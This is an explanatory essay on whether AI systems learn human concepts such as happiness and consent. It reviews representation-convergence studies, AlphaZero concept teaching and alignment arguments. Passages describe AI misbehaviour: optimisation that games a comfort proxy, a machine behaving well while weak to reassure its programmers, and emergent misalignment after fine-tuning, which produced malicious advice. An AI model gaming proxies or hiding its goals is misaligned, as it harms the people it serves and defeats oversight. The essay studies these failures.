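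For any set of questions, the text fetched can't be shorter on average than the information in the answers. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every set at once. Suppose visitors to the hospital may ask whether the lamp is on or whether the patient needs a painkiller, which depends only on pain. With one notebook for light and one for pain, answering either question requires reading one bit. With notebooks for light and mismatch, the painkiller question requires two bits, because the clerk needs both notebooks to work out whether the patient is in pain. Both systems describe the whole room in two bits, so ordinary compression wouldn't favour either.

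Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same questions must correspond. Each concept, taken together with the more general concepts above it, is a function of its counterpart in the other system. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that agreement between natural latents is a special case of this. They also explain that a good condensation exists roughly when a single observation, or a small group of them, determines every latent behind it. When a condensation is imperfect, information about one concept can leak into neighbouring ones, and Eisenstat's general theorem allows for this by comparing slightly larger groups of concepts.

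Demski is enthusiastic about the theory but lists serious limits. Some data have no perfect or even approximate condensation. The theory accounts for the work of fetching information but not the work of computing with it. Its results also depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on the clerk fetching every tagged notebook, and Demski finds both assumptions artificial.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) describes the central claim of condensation theory as, roughly, that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are. But the answer is right only for a given list of questions. If nobody asks about the painkiller, there is no reason to give pain its own notebook. Condensation therefore leaves room for human needs to influence human concepts, and an AI that faced different questions could condense the same hospital data differently without making a mistake.

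### Would an AI think in alien concepts?

Yudkowsky has expected much less overlap between human and AI concepts. In 2022 he described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doubted that its thoughts would translate into human ones even if people could read them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that this expectation is the main source of their disagreement. By "delta" he means a small difference in assumptions that explains most of the differences in two people's conclusions.

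Wentworth agrees that the stakes are high, and thinks a 99% probability of doom is reasonable if natural abstraction basically fails. In that case, an AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own concept of "human", and might replace people with something that fitted the concept and used fewer resources. If natural abstraction works, most human concepts have a fairly short translation into the AI's ontology, and most technical approaches to alignment remain possible. He gives Yudkowsky's view about a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

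Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his 2022 statement. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects an AI's concepts about possible actions to diverge more from human ones, and "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, to diverge most. His example is "easy to understand", a concept that an AI with nothing like human effort might lack. It might instead record how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem. He considers human values "heavily reflective". In support, a commenter pointed out that many of the things people want for their own sake are inner states, such as being happy or free of pain, and that people also want some control over their own futures.

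This objection is more precise than the general claim that an AI would be alien, but it may prove less than Yudkowsky thinks. A person who uses the concept of pain can rely on her own experience of it. An AI without pain can't do that, but human pain is still a fact about its environment, like the boiling point of water. Another commenter argued that an AI which predicts people will probably represent their values explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict what they do. People even represent values that don't exist yet, as when they guess what a young cousin will care about as an adult.

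Wentworth has described how a capable AI could fail to arrive at human concepts. An AI that simulates the world as quantum fields could work out which sounds from its speaker lead to which physical results, and emit the ones that serve its goals. But no realistic computer could simulate a person at that level, and limited computing power is what makes short summaries useful. If an AI had no access to human concepts at all, as the extreme version of the alien view holds, it also couldn't learn from human books. It would have to rediscover science by experiment, which would take a long time.

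The moderate version seems more likely to be right. It predicts good agreement between humans and AI about electrons and trees, but less agreement about concepts that depend on what it is like to be human. These include many of the concepts an AI would need to serve human values.

### Do happiness, consent and dignity qualify?

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate natural latents with gases, dice, coins and random processes, so it is an open question whether value concepts meet the two conditions. The answer may differ between concepts.

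Suppose a man is equally likely to be happy or unhappy on a given weekend, and each outward sign of his mood is right 90% of the time. If X₁ is one sign from Saturday and X₂ is one from Sunday, each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about his mood. The theorem's bound is then 0.94 bits, which is almost worthless because there is only one bit of uncertainty about his mood to begin with. With five signs from each day, the uncertainty falls to about 0.04 bits and the bound to 0.09. So happiness could easily be a natural latent for an observer with enough evidence.

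This calculation assumes that the signs go wrong independently, which is false if the man is pretending. If he hides his unhappiness from his children all weekend, all ten signs are wrong together. Saturday's and Sunday's behaviour then both reflect the mood he presents, and an AI that learned only from behaviour might form the concept "seems happy", which is the confusion the woman on the train wants to avoid. Other evidence, such as a private diary or how he behaves when he thinks he is alone, would help because the pretence doesn't affect it in the same way. A natural latent over all of this evidence would have to distinguish his mood from his performance.

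Consent to an operation leaves several records: a signed form, the surgeon's notes and the patient's memory of the conversation. These usually agree, so any one of them is enough to tell whether the patient consented. They disagree in the cases people care about most, such as when a relative pressured the patient or the patient misunderstood the risks. How much the patient must understand is also partly a convention, but conventions can become natural latents too. When courts and hospitals apply the same standard thousands of times, it can be inferred from many different sources, and an AI has to learn it to predict what they will do.

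Dignity looks harder because both supporters and opponents of assisted dying appeal to it. Someone who read only one side would do badly at predicting how the other side uses the word. This suggests that redundancy fails for dignity as a single concept, though it might still hold for narrower concepts, such as not being humiliated and having control over one's own body.

Some concepts raise a different problem because they apply to relations between things. A commenter on the 2023 critique asked how the theory could account for the number three, since no single object in a group of three on a floor carries the information that there are three. Fairness is similar, because a single slice of cake doesn't show whether the cake was divided fairly. The theory may still cover such concepts if the parts are whole situations, such as a family dividing things on two different days, but then the result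 depends even more on how someone chooses the parts.

Researchers could test any of these concepts by collecting two separate bodies of evidence about the same people, such as medical records and private messages, and training one model on each. If the concept satisfies redundancy, researchers should be able to recover the same answer about who is in pain or who consented from either model. If it satisfies mediation, then once they know that answer, neither body of evidence should help predict the other. If one still does, the concept is missing something the two share. The most informative cases would be those where the usual signs conflict, such as patients who hide their pain, because a model that had learned only the outward signs would fail on them.

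## How closely do trained networks' representations match human ones?

A trained network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can't read such a list from a person, so they check whether inputs with similar embeddings are also the ones people judge to be alike. Most of this work concerns objects, words and pictures, and very little concerns concepts such as consent or dignity.

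### How researchers measure similarity

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. Given a tomato, a cabbage and a fire engine, someone who picks the fire engine is sorting by kind, and someone who picks the cabbage is sorting by colour. For a network, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar embeddings and treat the third as its choice. Random guessing would match a person's answer a third of the time. With enough answers, researchers can work out which dimensions, such as "red" or "edible", best explain the choices. However, a person and a network can pick the same picture for different reasons, and the method works best for things that people can photograph.

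Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of items in each of two systems, then correlates the two sets of distances, so it can compare systems with completely different formats. The hospital room from earlier shows what the result means if we leave out temperature and define the distance between two states as the number of variables on which they differ. The nurse's variables are light and pain, and the machine's are light and mismatch.

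| Pair of states | Nurse's distance | Machine's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, comfortable / dark, in pain | 1 | 1 |
| Dark, comfortable / lit, comfortable | 1 | 2 |
| Dark, comfortable / lit, in pain | 2 | 1 |
| Dark, in pain / lit, comfortable | 2 | 1 |
| Dark, in pain / lit, in pain | 1 | 2 |
| Lit, comfortable / lit, in pain | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is −0.5, so RSA detects a difference that the nurse couldn't see from her dark rooms. But the machine's model holds exactly the same information as hers, so a low score doesn't show that a distinction is missing. A model can also score high while lacking a distinction. Suppose the nurse's model has ten equally important yes/no features and the machine's has all of them except pain. Their distances would still correlate at about 0.95 (the square root of nine tenths). An overall similarity score is therefore weak evidence about whether a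 network can express any particular value.

Two other measures appear often in this research. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, also compares all the pairs at once, but the few directions in which the items vary most dominate the result. Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each item's closest neighbours, usually the closest ten, that are the same in both systems. It ignores how far away the neighbours are.

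Another approach compares how efficiently people and networks compress information, using ideas related to rate-distortion theory. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) gives the example of someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground and remembers a big scary dog near kids. According to the paper, its measures of compression and geometry don't capture everything about human abstraction. The example shows one gap, since "brown Labrador near playground" is about as short as "big scary dog near kids" but leaves out the danger to the children.

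### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that networks converge. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks learn to model the things that cast them.

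Their argument starts from an idealised world of separate events. Some networks learn by guessing whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under suitable conditions, the best such network gives each pair of observations a similarity of

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

plus a constant. P(a, b) is how often the two occur together, and P(a) · P(b) is how often they would do so by chance. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as chance predicts, and K is log 5. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these frequencies are the same in pictures and in text, so a network that sees only pictures and one that reads only text should learn the same similarities.

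Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect something similar outside the idealised world. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution among those they can represent, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The first reason resembles Dalla Riva's result that new tasks can only add to the distinctions a perfect code must keep. It also implies, as Huh and colleagues accept, that a system built for one narrow purpose may be an exception, taking shortcuts and sharing little with other systems.

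They then compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision with language, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. In a separate test on colour words, models trained on text roughly reproduced the layout of colours that people perceive, and so did statistics about which colours occur together in images.

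The vision-language overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also point out that pictures and text don't carry the same information, since a sentence can't fully convey a solar eclipse and a picture can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech". This is a serious limitation for values, because many of them, like freedom of speech, are hard to show in a picture.

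### Is the convergence real?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger networks can appear more alike than smaller ones when they are not. First, CKA and similar measures find some similarity even between unrelated networks when embeddings have many dimensions and the sample has few items. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match well by chance.

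To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer went with their own text, and recalculated the best match many times. This gave a threshold τ that chance alone rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below τ counts as zero. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree about which things are near each other, but not about how near they are.

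Later papers disagree about how far this agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The researchers joined all the items in each model into a single network of links with the smallest possible total length, then compared the networks. More capable models shared more links, though the trend flattened when shared links also had to be similar in length. But such a network always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that these links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the new measure mostly repeats the older comparison of nearest neighbours.

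Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. The similarity that CKA measures by chance rises with the number of directions in which a layer's activity varies, so subtracting it can remove a real trend along with a false one. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. With a different choice of layers, the trend kept its sign, so they consider it an open question whether networks converge in their overall geometry.

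They also show mathematically how networks could agree on which pairs of items are further apart but not on how much further. In a simplified model, two networks learn the same relationships from plentiful data but with different training objectives. If one places two items at a squared distance D, the other places them at 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a setting of the training method. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.8 and 1.7. The second pair is still further apart, but the ratio between the squared distances falls from four to about two. More data wouldn't remove this difference. An AI that learned from such a representation could agree with people about which harms are most alike and still misjudge how alike they are.

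### What happens with more pictures?

All these studies of neighbours used about a thousand captioned pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too few. If a collection contains only a handful of cars, a car's nearest neighbours will be the other cars in both a vision model and a language model, because nothing else is similar. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour can be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a car whose caption names the same make in the language model.

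For one pair of models, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself can't explain the whole drop. But Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of it to the finer scale of the comparison. Ten items are about 1% of the small collection and less than a millionth of the large one. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% in each collection instead, the overlap stayed stable.

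They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently, like two of von Uexküll's umwelten. Some of their other results show less of a split between coarse and fine agreement. They used RSA to compare vision with language on a collection of labelled photographs with long captions, taking the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. Vision and language reached 77–85% of that ceiling for the order of items within a category, and 84% (0.79 against 0.94) for the layout of the categories themselves. The neighbour counts are therefore better evidence for the split than these figures. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100–250 words, which suggests that missing description isn't the only cause of the gap.

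If trained networks' representations differ from human ones in the fine details, this matters for values, because a patient who consents freely and one who consents under pressure from a relative belong to the same broad category.

### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

Similarity scores don't show whether anyone could use the structure that two networks share. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested this by translating text embeddings from one model's format into another's without any examples of which embeddings correspond. Their method uses one collection of embeddings from each model, and the two collections come from different texts.

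Translating between two models' embeddings can work if the two collections have the same overall shape, much as someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. The method converts both formats into a common one and relies partly on cycle consistency, which requires that an embedding translated into the other format and back end up where it started. De Blanc used a similar idea to connect two world models. The method's translations pointed in nearly the same direction as the second model's own embeddings, even when the models differed in design, size and training data. Jha and colleagues warn that this is a security risk, because someone who steals a database of embeddings could learn sensitive information about the underlying documents.

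The result is stronger evidence of shared structure than a correlation, because the translation has to work on texts it hasn't seen. But the models all learned from human writing, so the result doesn't show that a human concept has a counterpart in a network trained on something else. Like de Blanc's method, this method can't distinguish two concepts with interchangeable roles, such as the museum's painting and its copy. Close agreement in direction may also hide small errors, and a small error could be enough to change "he agreed" to "he gave in".

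### How do networks compare with people?

Two networks can agree with each other and both differ from people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared vision models with human similarity judgments. A model's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched people, but its training data and objective had a much larger effect. The models represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as royal or sports-related objects. This makes sense, since a crown and a throne don't look alike and only a social institution connects them.

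A simple linear transformation repaired much of the mismatch. When the researchers fitted it to human answers from one data set, the models also matched people substantially better on two others. The models must therefore have already held the relevant information but given it the wrong weight, so they were closer to meeting the demand of expressibility than their similarity scores suggested.

Networks can also reach human-like answers by relying on different features. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) extracted the dimensions behind similarity judgments in people and in vision networks. Many of the networks' dimensions seemed familiar, but people relied mostly on what objects are, while networks relied mostly on what objects look like. Even network dimensions that seemed to match human ones were less consistent and included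 some things that didn't fit their apparent meaning. A network like this might sort most photographs of happy people correctly by recognizing smiles rather than happiness.

Language models have a different weakness, which is representing sensation and movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models matched people closely in areas that don't depend on the senses, including emotion, but did worse on what things feel like or how people move to use them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the paper links to its additional training on images. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, describe language models as useful because they can show how much of a concept comes from language alone.

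Trained networks' representations appear to match human ones to a large degree. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models infer concepts from context and examined the representations they formed. These representations predicted human judgments well and aligned closely with activity in human brains. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites earlier evidence that a language model's embedding of a picture's caption aligns with the brain activity of someone who sees only the picture.

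None of these measures can establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how representations vary together can't settle what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something in a mind responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it could mean "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". The same doubt applies to whether a network represents "is happy" or "seems happy", because the two will produce almost the same similarities if the people in its training data usually look the way they feel.

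### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person, learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network, an overlap that human text can't explain.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, then looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They chose positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero looks ahead by exploring possible lines of play, so for each position the researchers had the line it preferred and some lines it rejected. They searched for a direction v in the network's activity that satisfies

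v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along a rejected one. Any such direction records something that the better line has more of. The researchers also looked for directions that AlphaZero's plans tried to reduce, and in each case chose the simplest direction that fitted.

Many of these candidates were familiar, or applied to only one position. To remove them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new positions. They kept a concept only if the earlier version could learn it, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept was easier to build from the network's activity during AlphaZero's games than during human games, and discarded the 27.1% that were not. Fewer than 2% of the original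 candidates passed both tests.

In the next stage, four grandmasters each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each concept had four puzzles, so these percentages are out of 12 puzzles per test for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, with the fourth player improving by one puzzle.

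One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn would attack it, then retreated. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square. AlphaZero's detour seems less efficient, but it lured the pawn forward, and the resulting weakness made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The player missed all four puzzles for this concept at first and solved two of four afterwards. Teaching seems to have failed for another concept, which involved gaining space at the cost of material. One player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards.

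The improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. No comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero games, so the players may have improved partly because they learned to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues also counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's choice, and the two sets of puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The researchers did include a control for the student networks, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

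AlphaZero's concepts were strongly linked to familiar ideas such as space and recapturing pieces. The main difference was in when AlphaZero applied them and how much weight it gave them. Beginners learn to bring the king to safety early, for example, but AlphaZero sometimes leaves it exposed. Human players and AlphaZero also had the same board, rules and aim, so most of their ontology was shared from the start. Because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn, we can't tell from their results how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans couldn't learn.

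### Does similarity grow with capability?

Huh and colleagues predicted that language models would become more similar to vision models as they grew stronger. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, including recent ones. The trend partly continued on two measures tied to predicting text and everyday language. It levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the trend line from older models predicted the newer models' similarity to vision models less accurately than the newer models' average did. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between ability and similarity appears only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

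*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that training made language models less alike. Among models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the average CKA was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. This drop may overstate the effect of training, because chance inflates CKA, and two untrained networks of the same design can score highly simply because neither has learned to distinguish some inputs from others. The paper also found that trained models were most alike on problems too hard for them to solve, and in the layers that process the input, before those that settle on an answer. It compares this pattern across layers to mammals, whose early visual systems are similar although the brain areas that use vision to plan and act differ greatly.

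These findings are mostly about how networks compare with each other. Size made almost no difference to how closely the vision models of 2022 matched people, and GPT-4's improvement coincided with a new kind of training data. Studies of internal activity need access to a model's inner workings, which the developers of the strongest commercial systems don't publish. So there is no good evidence that greater ability by itself makes a network more human-like, or that it reliably makes one less so.

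Training data explains more of the similarity. Language models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into friends, debts and insults, so a model has to keep track of those categories to predict the next word. Even vision models trained without text learn from photographs that people thought worth taking. In tests by Huh and colleagues, a vision model trained on captions matched language models better than other vision models did, and lost some of that advantage after further training on sorting pictures into categories. They add that researchers often try to build systems that think like people and may discard those that don't. AlphaZero learned human-like concepts without human data, but those concepts concern a game whose rules people wrote, and they help it win. Nothing comparable would lead a self-taught system to a concept of dignity unless its tasks depended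 on how people use the word.

Direct comparisons of value concepts are scarce. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested language models on morally significant actions and found that they matched people's similarity judgments only weakly. These scores may understate what the models represent, as similarity scores did for the vision models of 2022 until researchers reweighted their embeddings. Researchers could fit the same kind of reweighting to people's judgments about some actions and test it on others, which would show whether the language models lack the moral distinctions or give them the wrong weight.

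## Does having a human concept make an AI act on it as people would?

A network can group actions much as people do and still behave badly. Its concept may match the human one in ordinary cases but differ in extreme ones. The network may also have the right concept but pursue something else, like a cook who knows about his guests' nut allergies and serves almond cake anyway.

### Learning "smile" from examples

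In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, so such faces would not fool it.

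Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* argues that no realistic set of labelled examples can single out one concept. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every image into yes or no, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each labelled image only halves the number of candidates. Suppose three smiling people are labelled yes, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars are labelled no. A concept that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits these labels as well as one that excludes them, so the learner's inductive bias determines which of the two it learns.

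The count alone doesn't show that a machine will choose badly, because it applies equally to a child learning the word "smile", and children learn it anyway. Every learner needs some bias, and if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many learners will have similar biases.

Yudkowsky's point about new cases is stronger. Terri Schiavo was an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal fight over whether to end her life support. Yudkowsky says that pictures of people in ancient Greece, labeled "alive" or "dead", could not teach an AI what to do in her case, because nobody then was on life support. People use moral reasoning to extend "alive" to a case like hers, and the labels would not include that reasoning.

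*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the idea that human values are too complex to predict in this way. People value many things as means to other things. Someone who wants a flu vaccination probably wants to avoid flu, so an observer who knows one of her values can infer others. The paper concludes that an AI with a good model of people's reasons could easily infer the normal human attitude to a large-scale catastrophe. This is a good reply to the molecular smiley faces example, since anyone who knows why people like smiles can tell that people would hate a galaxy full of tiny pictures of them. The argument helps less with the Schiavo case, because people who agreed about most things disagreed about her.

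### What a search does to small errors

A concept can be accurate in almost every case and still be dangerous as a goal. Suppose a machine plans a patient's care and scores each plan by how comfortable she will look. For 99,999 of every 100,000 plans, the score equals her real comfort, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across those plans. The remaining plan scores 101 but leaves her real comfort at 0, because it uses a drug that paralyses her face in a calm expression while she is in agony. The machine draws some plans at random and picks the one with the highest score.

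| Plans considered | Chance of picking the drug | Average real comfort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 50 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 98.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 90.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.99% | about 0 |

The score is equally accurate in every row. A moderate search makes the patient much better off, and a long one almost guarantees the worst result. Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because someone who checked 1,000 random plans would have a 99% chance of finding no error.

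The damage depends on the largest error, not the average one. If the score were never wrong by more than e points in either direction, the chosen plan could be at most 2e points worse than the best one. Underrating a plan does less harm than overrating one, since at worst the machine passes over a good plan. A high correlation between a machine's concept and a person's is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the machine searches hard for the best case.

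Fixing one error in the score can introduce another. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until it gets a high-scoring future. Any future in which the user presses the device's regret button gets a very low score. In the story, a burning beam kills the user just as she reaches for the button, so the button stays unpressed and the future gets a high score.

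Even a perfect concept would not prevent another kind of failure. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose concept of a smile matches Hibbard's in every case. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles, even though its builders wanted them to be happy. A commenter on the essay added that a machine might behave well while it was weak to reassure its programmers, so its good behaviour then would be poor evidence about its goal.

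### Knowing and caring

In 2013 writers on Less Wrong were debating the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care", which means that learning what the builders intended does not change a machine's goal. Sotala's comparison with hunger makes the same point. The problem is harder because builders give a machine its goal before it is intelligent enough to work out what they meant. The worry is about a genie that carries out its goal exactly as written, so the slogan is slightly misleading in suggesting one that ignores its instructions.

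Critics answer that a machine that responded to "make people happy" by wiring faces into smiles would be bad at language, and so unlikely to outwit anybody. Sotala told his own critic that this objection treats the machine's goal as an instruction that it interprets. Builders could still make "do what we mean" the goal, if they can specify it.

Language models have made that option much more realistic, because a developer can refer to honesty or kindness by name instead of defining it. The models also usually do what users intend, rather than only predicting it. Some people have argued that those who expected alignment to be very hard should therefore be more optimistic. A common reply is that nobody doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was always getting it to care about them.

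That answer only partly matches what Yudkowsky wrote. In *Magical Categories*, he said that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of a category like "good". Language models are evidence that this is easier than he suggested, at least for the cases that people write about. But *Magical Categories* also describes an AI that has a perfect concept of a smile and the wrong goal, so he didn't invent the distinction between knowing and caring later as an excuse.

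It is less clear how well the words would work as a goal for a much stronger system. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* discusses a proposal to find an AI's concept of what people want and connect it directly to the part of the AI that searches for plans. According to the essay, this should work for a while. But a model learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, and as it learns more, the concept could turn into any of several more precise ones. The essay suggests making the connection part of training from start to finish, so that the concept improves along with the rest of the model. One commenter thought much of this was unnecessary because language models already follow natural-language descriptions well, but admitted that the surrounding text can easily mislead them.

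### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

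This result is directly relevant to whether models have human value concepts. A security flaw and praise for a dictator have little in common except that a malicious person might produce both. If training a model on one leads it to produce the other, the model must connect them somehow.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. Training on good advice had no such effect. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. This too caused broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example.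 Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training draws on something already in the model.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training and tested the features that had become more active. The most influential one responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

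In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this approach on four models with publicly available weights. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on harmless advice. Strengthening one feature in a model that had seen only harmless advice produced misalignment in 62% of answers, and weakening a feature in misaligned models could bring the rate down to about 1%. Features picked at random from those that had shifted almost never had a comparable effect. But only about a fifth of the features the researchers chose for their apparent meaning caused misalignment, so a plausible label is not enough to show what a feature does.

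Nadaf checked whether such a structure exists before any bad training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, so any difference in the model's activity had to come from how it represented the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. Removing the shared part from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared part to the original model's activity caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

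These experiments change the model's activity and observe the effect, so they are better evidence about what models use than the similarity scores from studies comparing networks with people. Nadaf's results come from one model, though, and one result fits poorly with the original finding. In his fine-tuning runs, flawed code led to misalignment in 1.8–5.2% of answers, and the same code presented as teaching material led to 4.5–8.0%. The difference in intent was visible in the first step of training but not in the model's eventual answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also varies across questions, and that a model's activity before fine-tuning can partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterward.

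### Is the concept evil, or a villain?

The toxic persona is a human concept, but it may not be the concept of doing harm. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening it made GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character. The model made more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. A separate feature for sarcasm and satire could cause those errors. In one of the models Vetter and colleagues studied, three features produced three different kinds of bad answer to the same question, one of which declared that everyone should worship the speaker. The models seem to have learned a range of stock characters from human writing.

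If so, "be good" may mean something like "be the kind of character who behaves well" to a language model. That could serve people well wherever human writing shows how such a character would act. It gives less assurance in situations no one has written about, which is where Yudkowsky expected learned concepts to fail.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for texts that strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those texts didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but training on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. They conclude that the format or the machine-written phrasing matters. This may be because a model can learn about a villain without acting like one, and its character changes more when the examples show an assistant behaving badly.

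### Easy to move in both directions

A developer can also look for a character trait directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains a technique called persona vectors, which starts from a plain-language description of a trait such as flattery. Researchers collect the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

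v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a positive multiple of v to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and a negative multiple weakens it. Developers can also measure how far activity lies along v to see whether a model's character is changing. A person can therefore start from an ordinary word and find a part of the network that affects behaviour, which is close to what identification requires.

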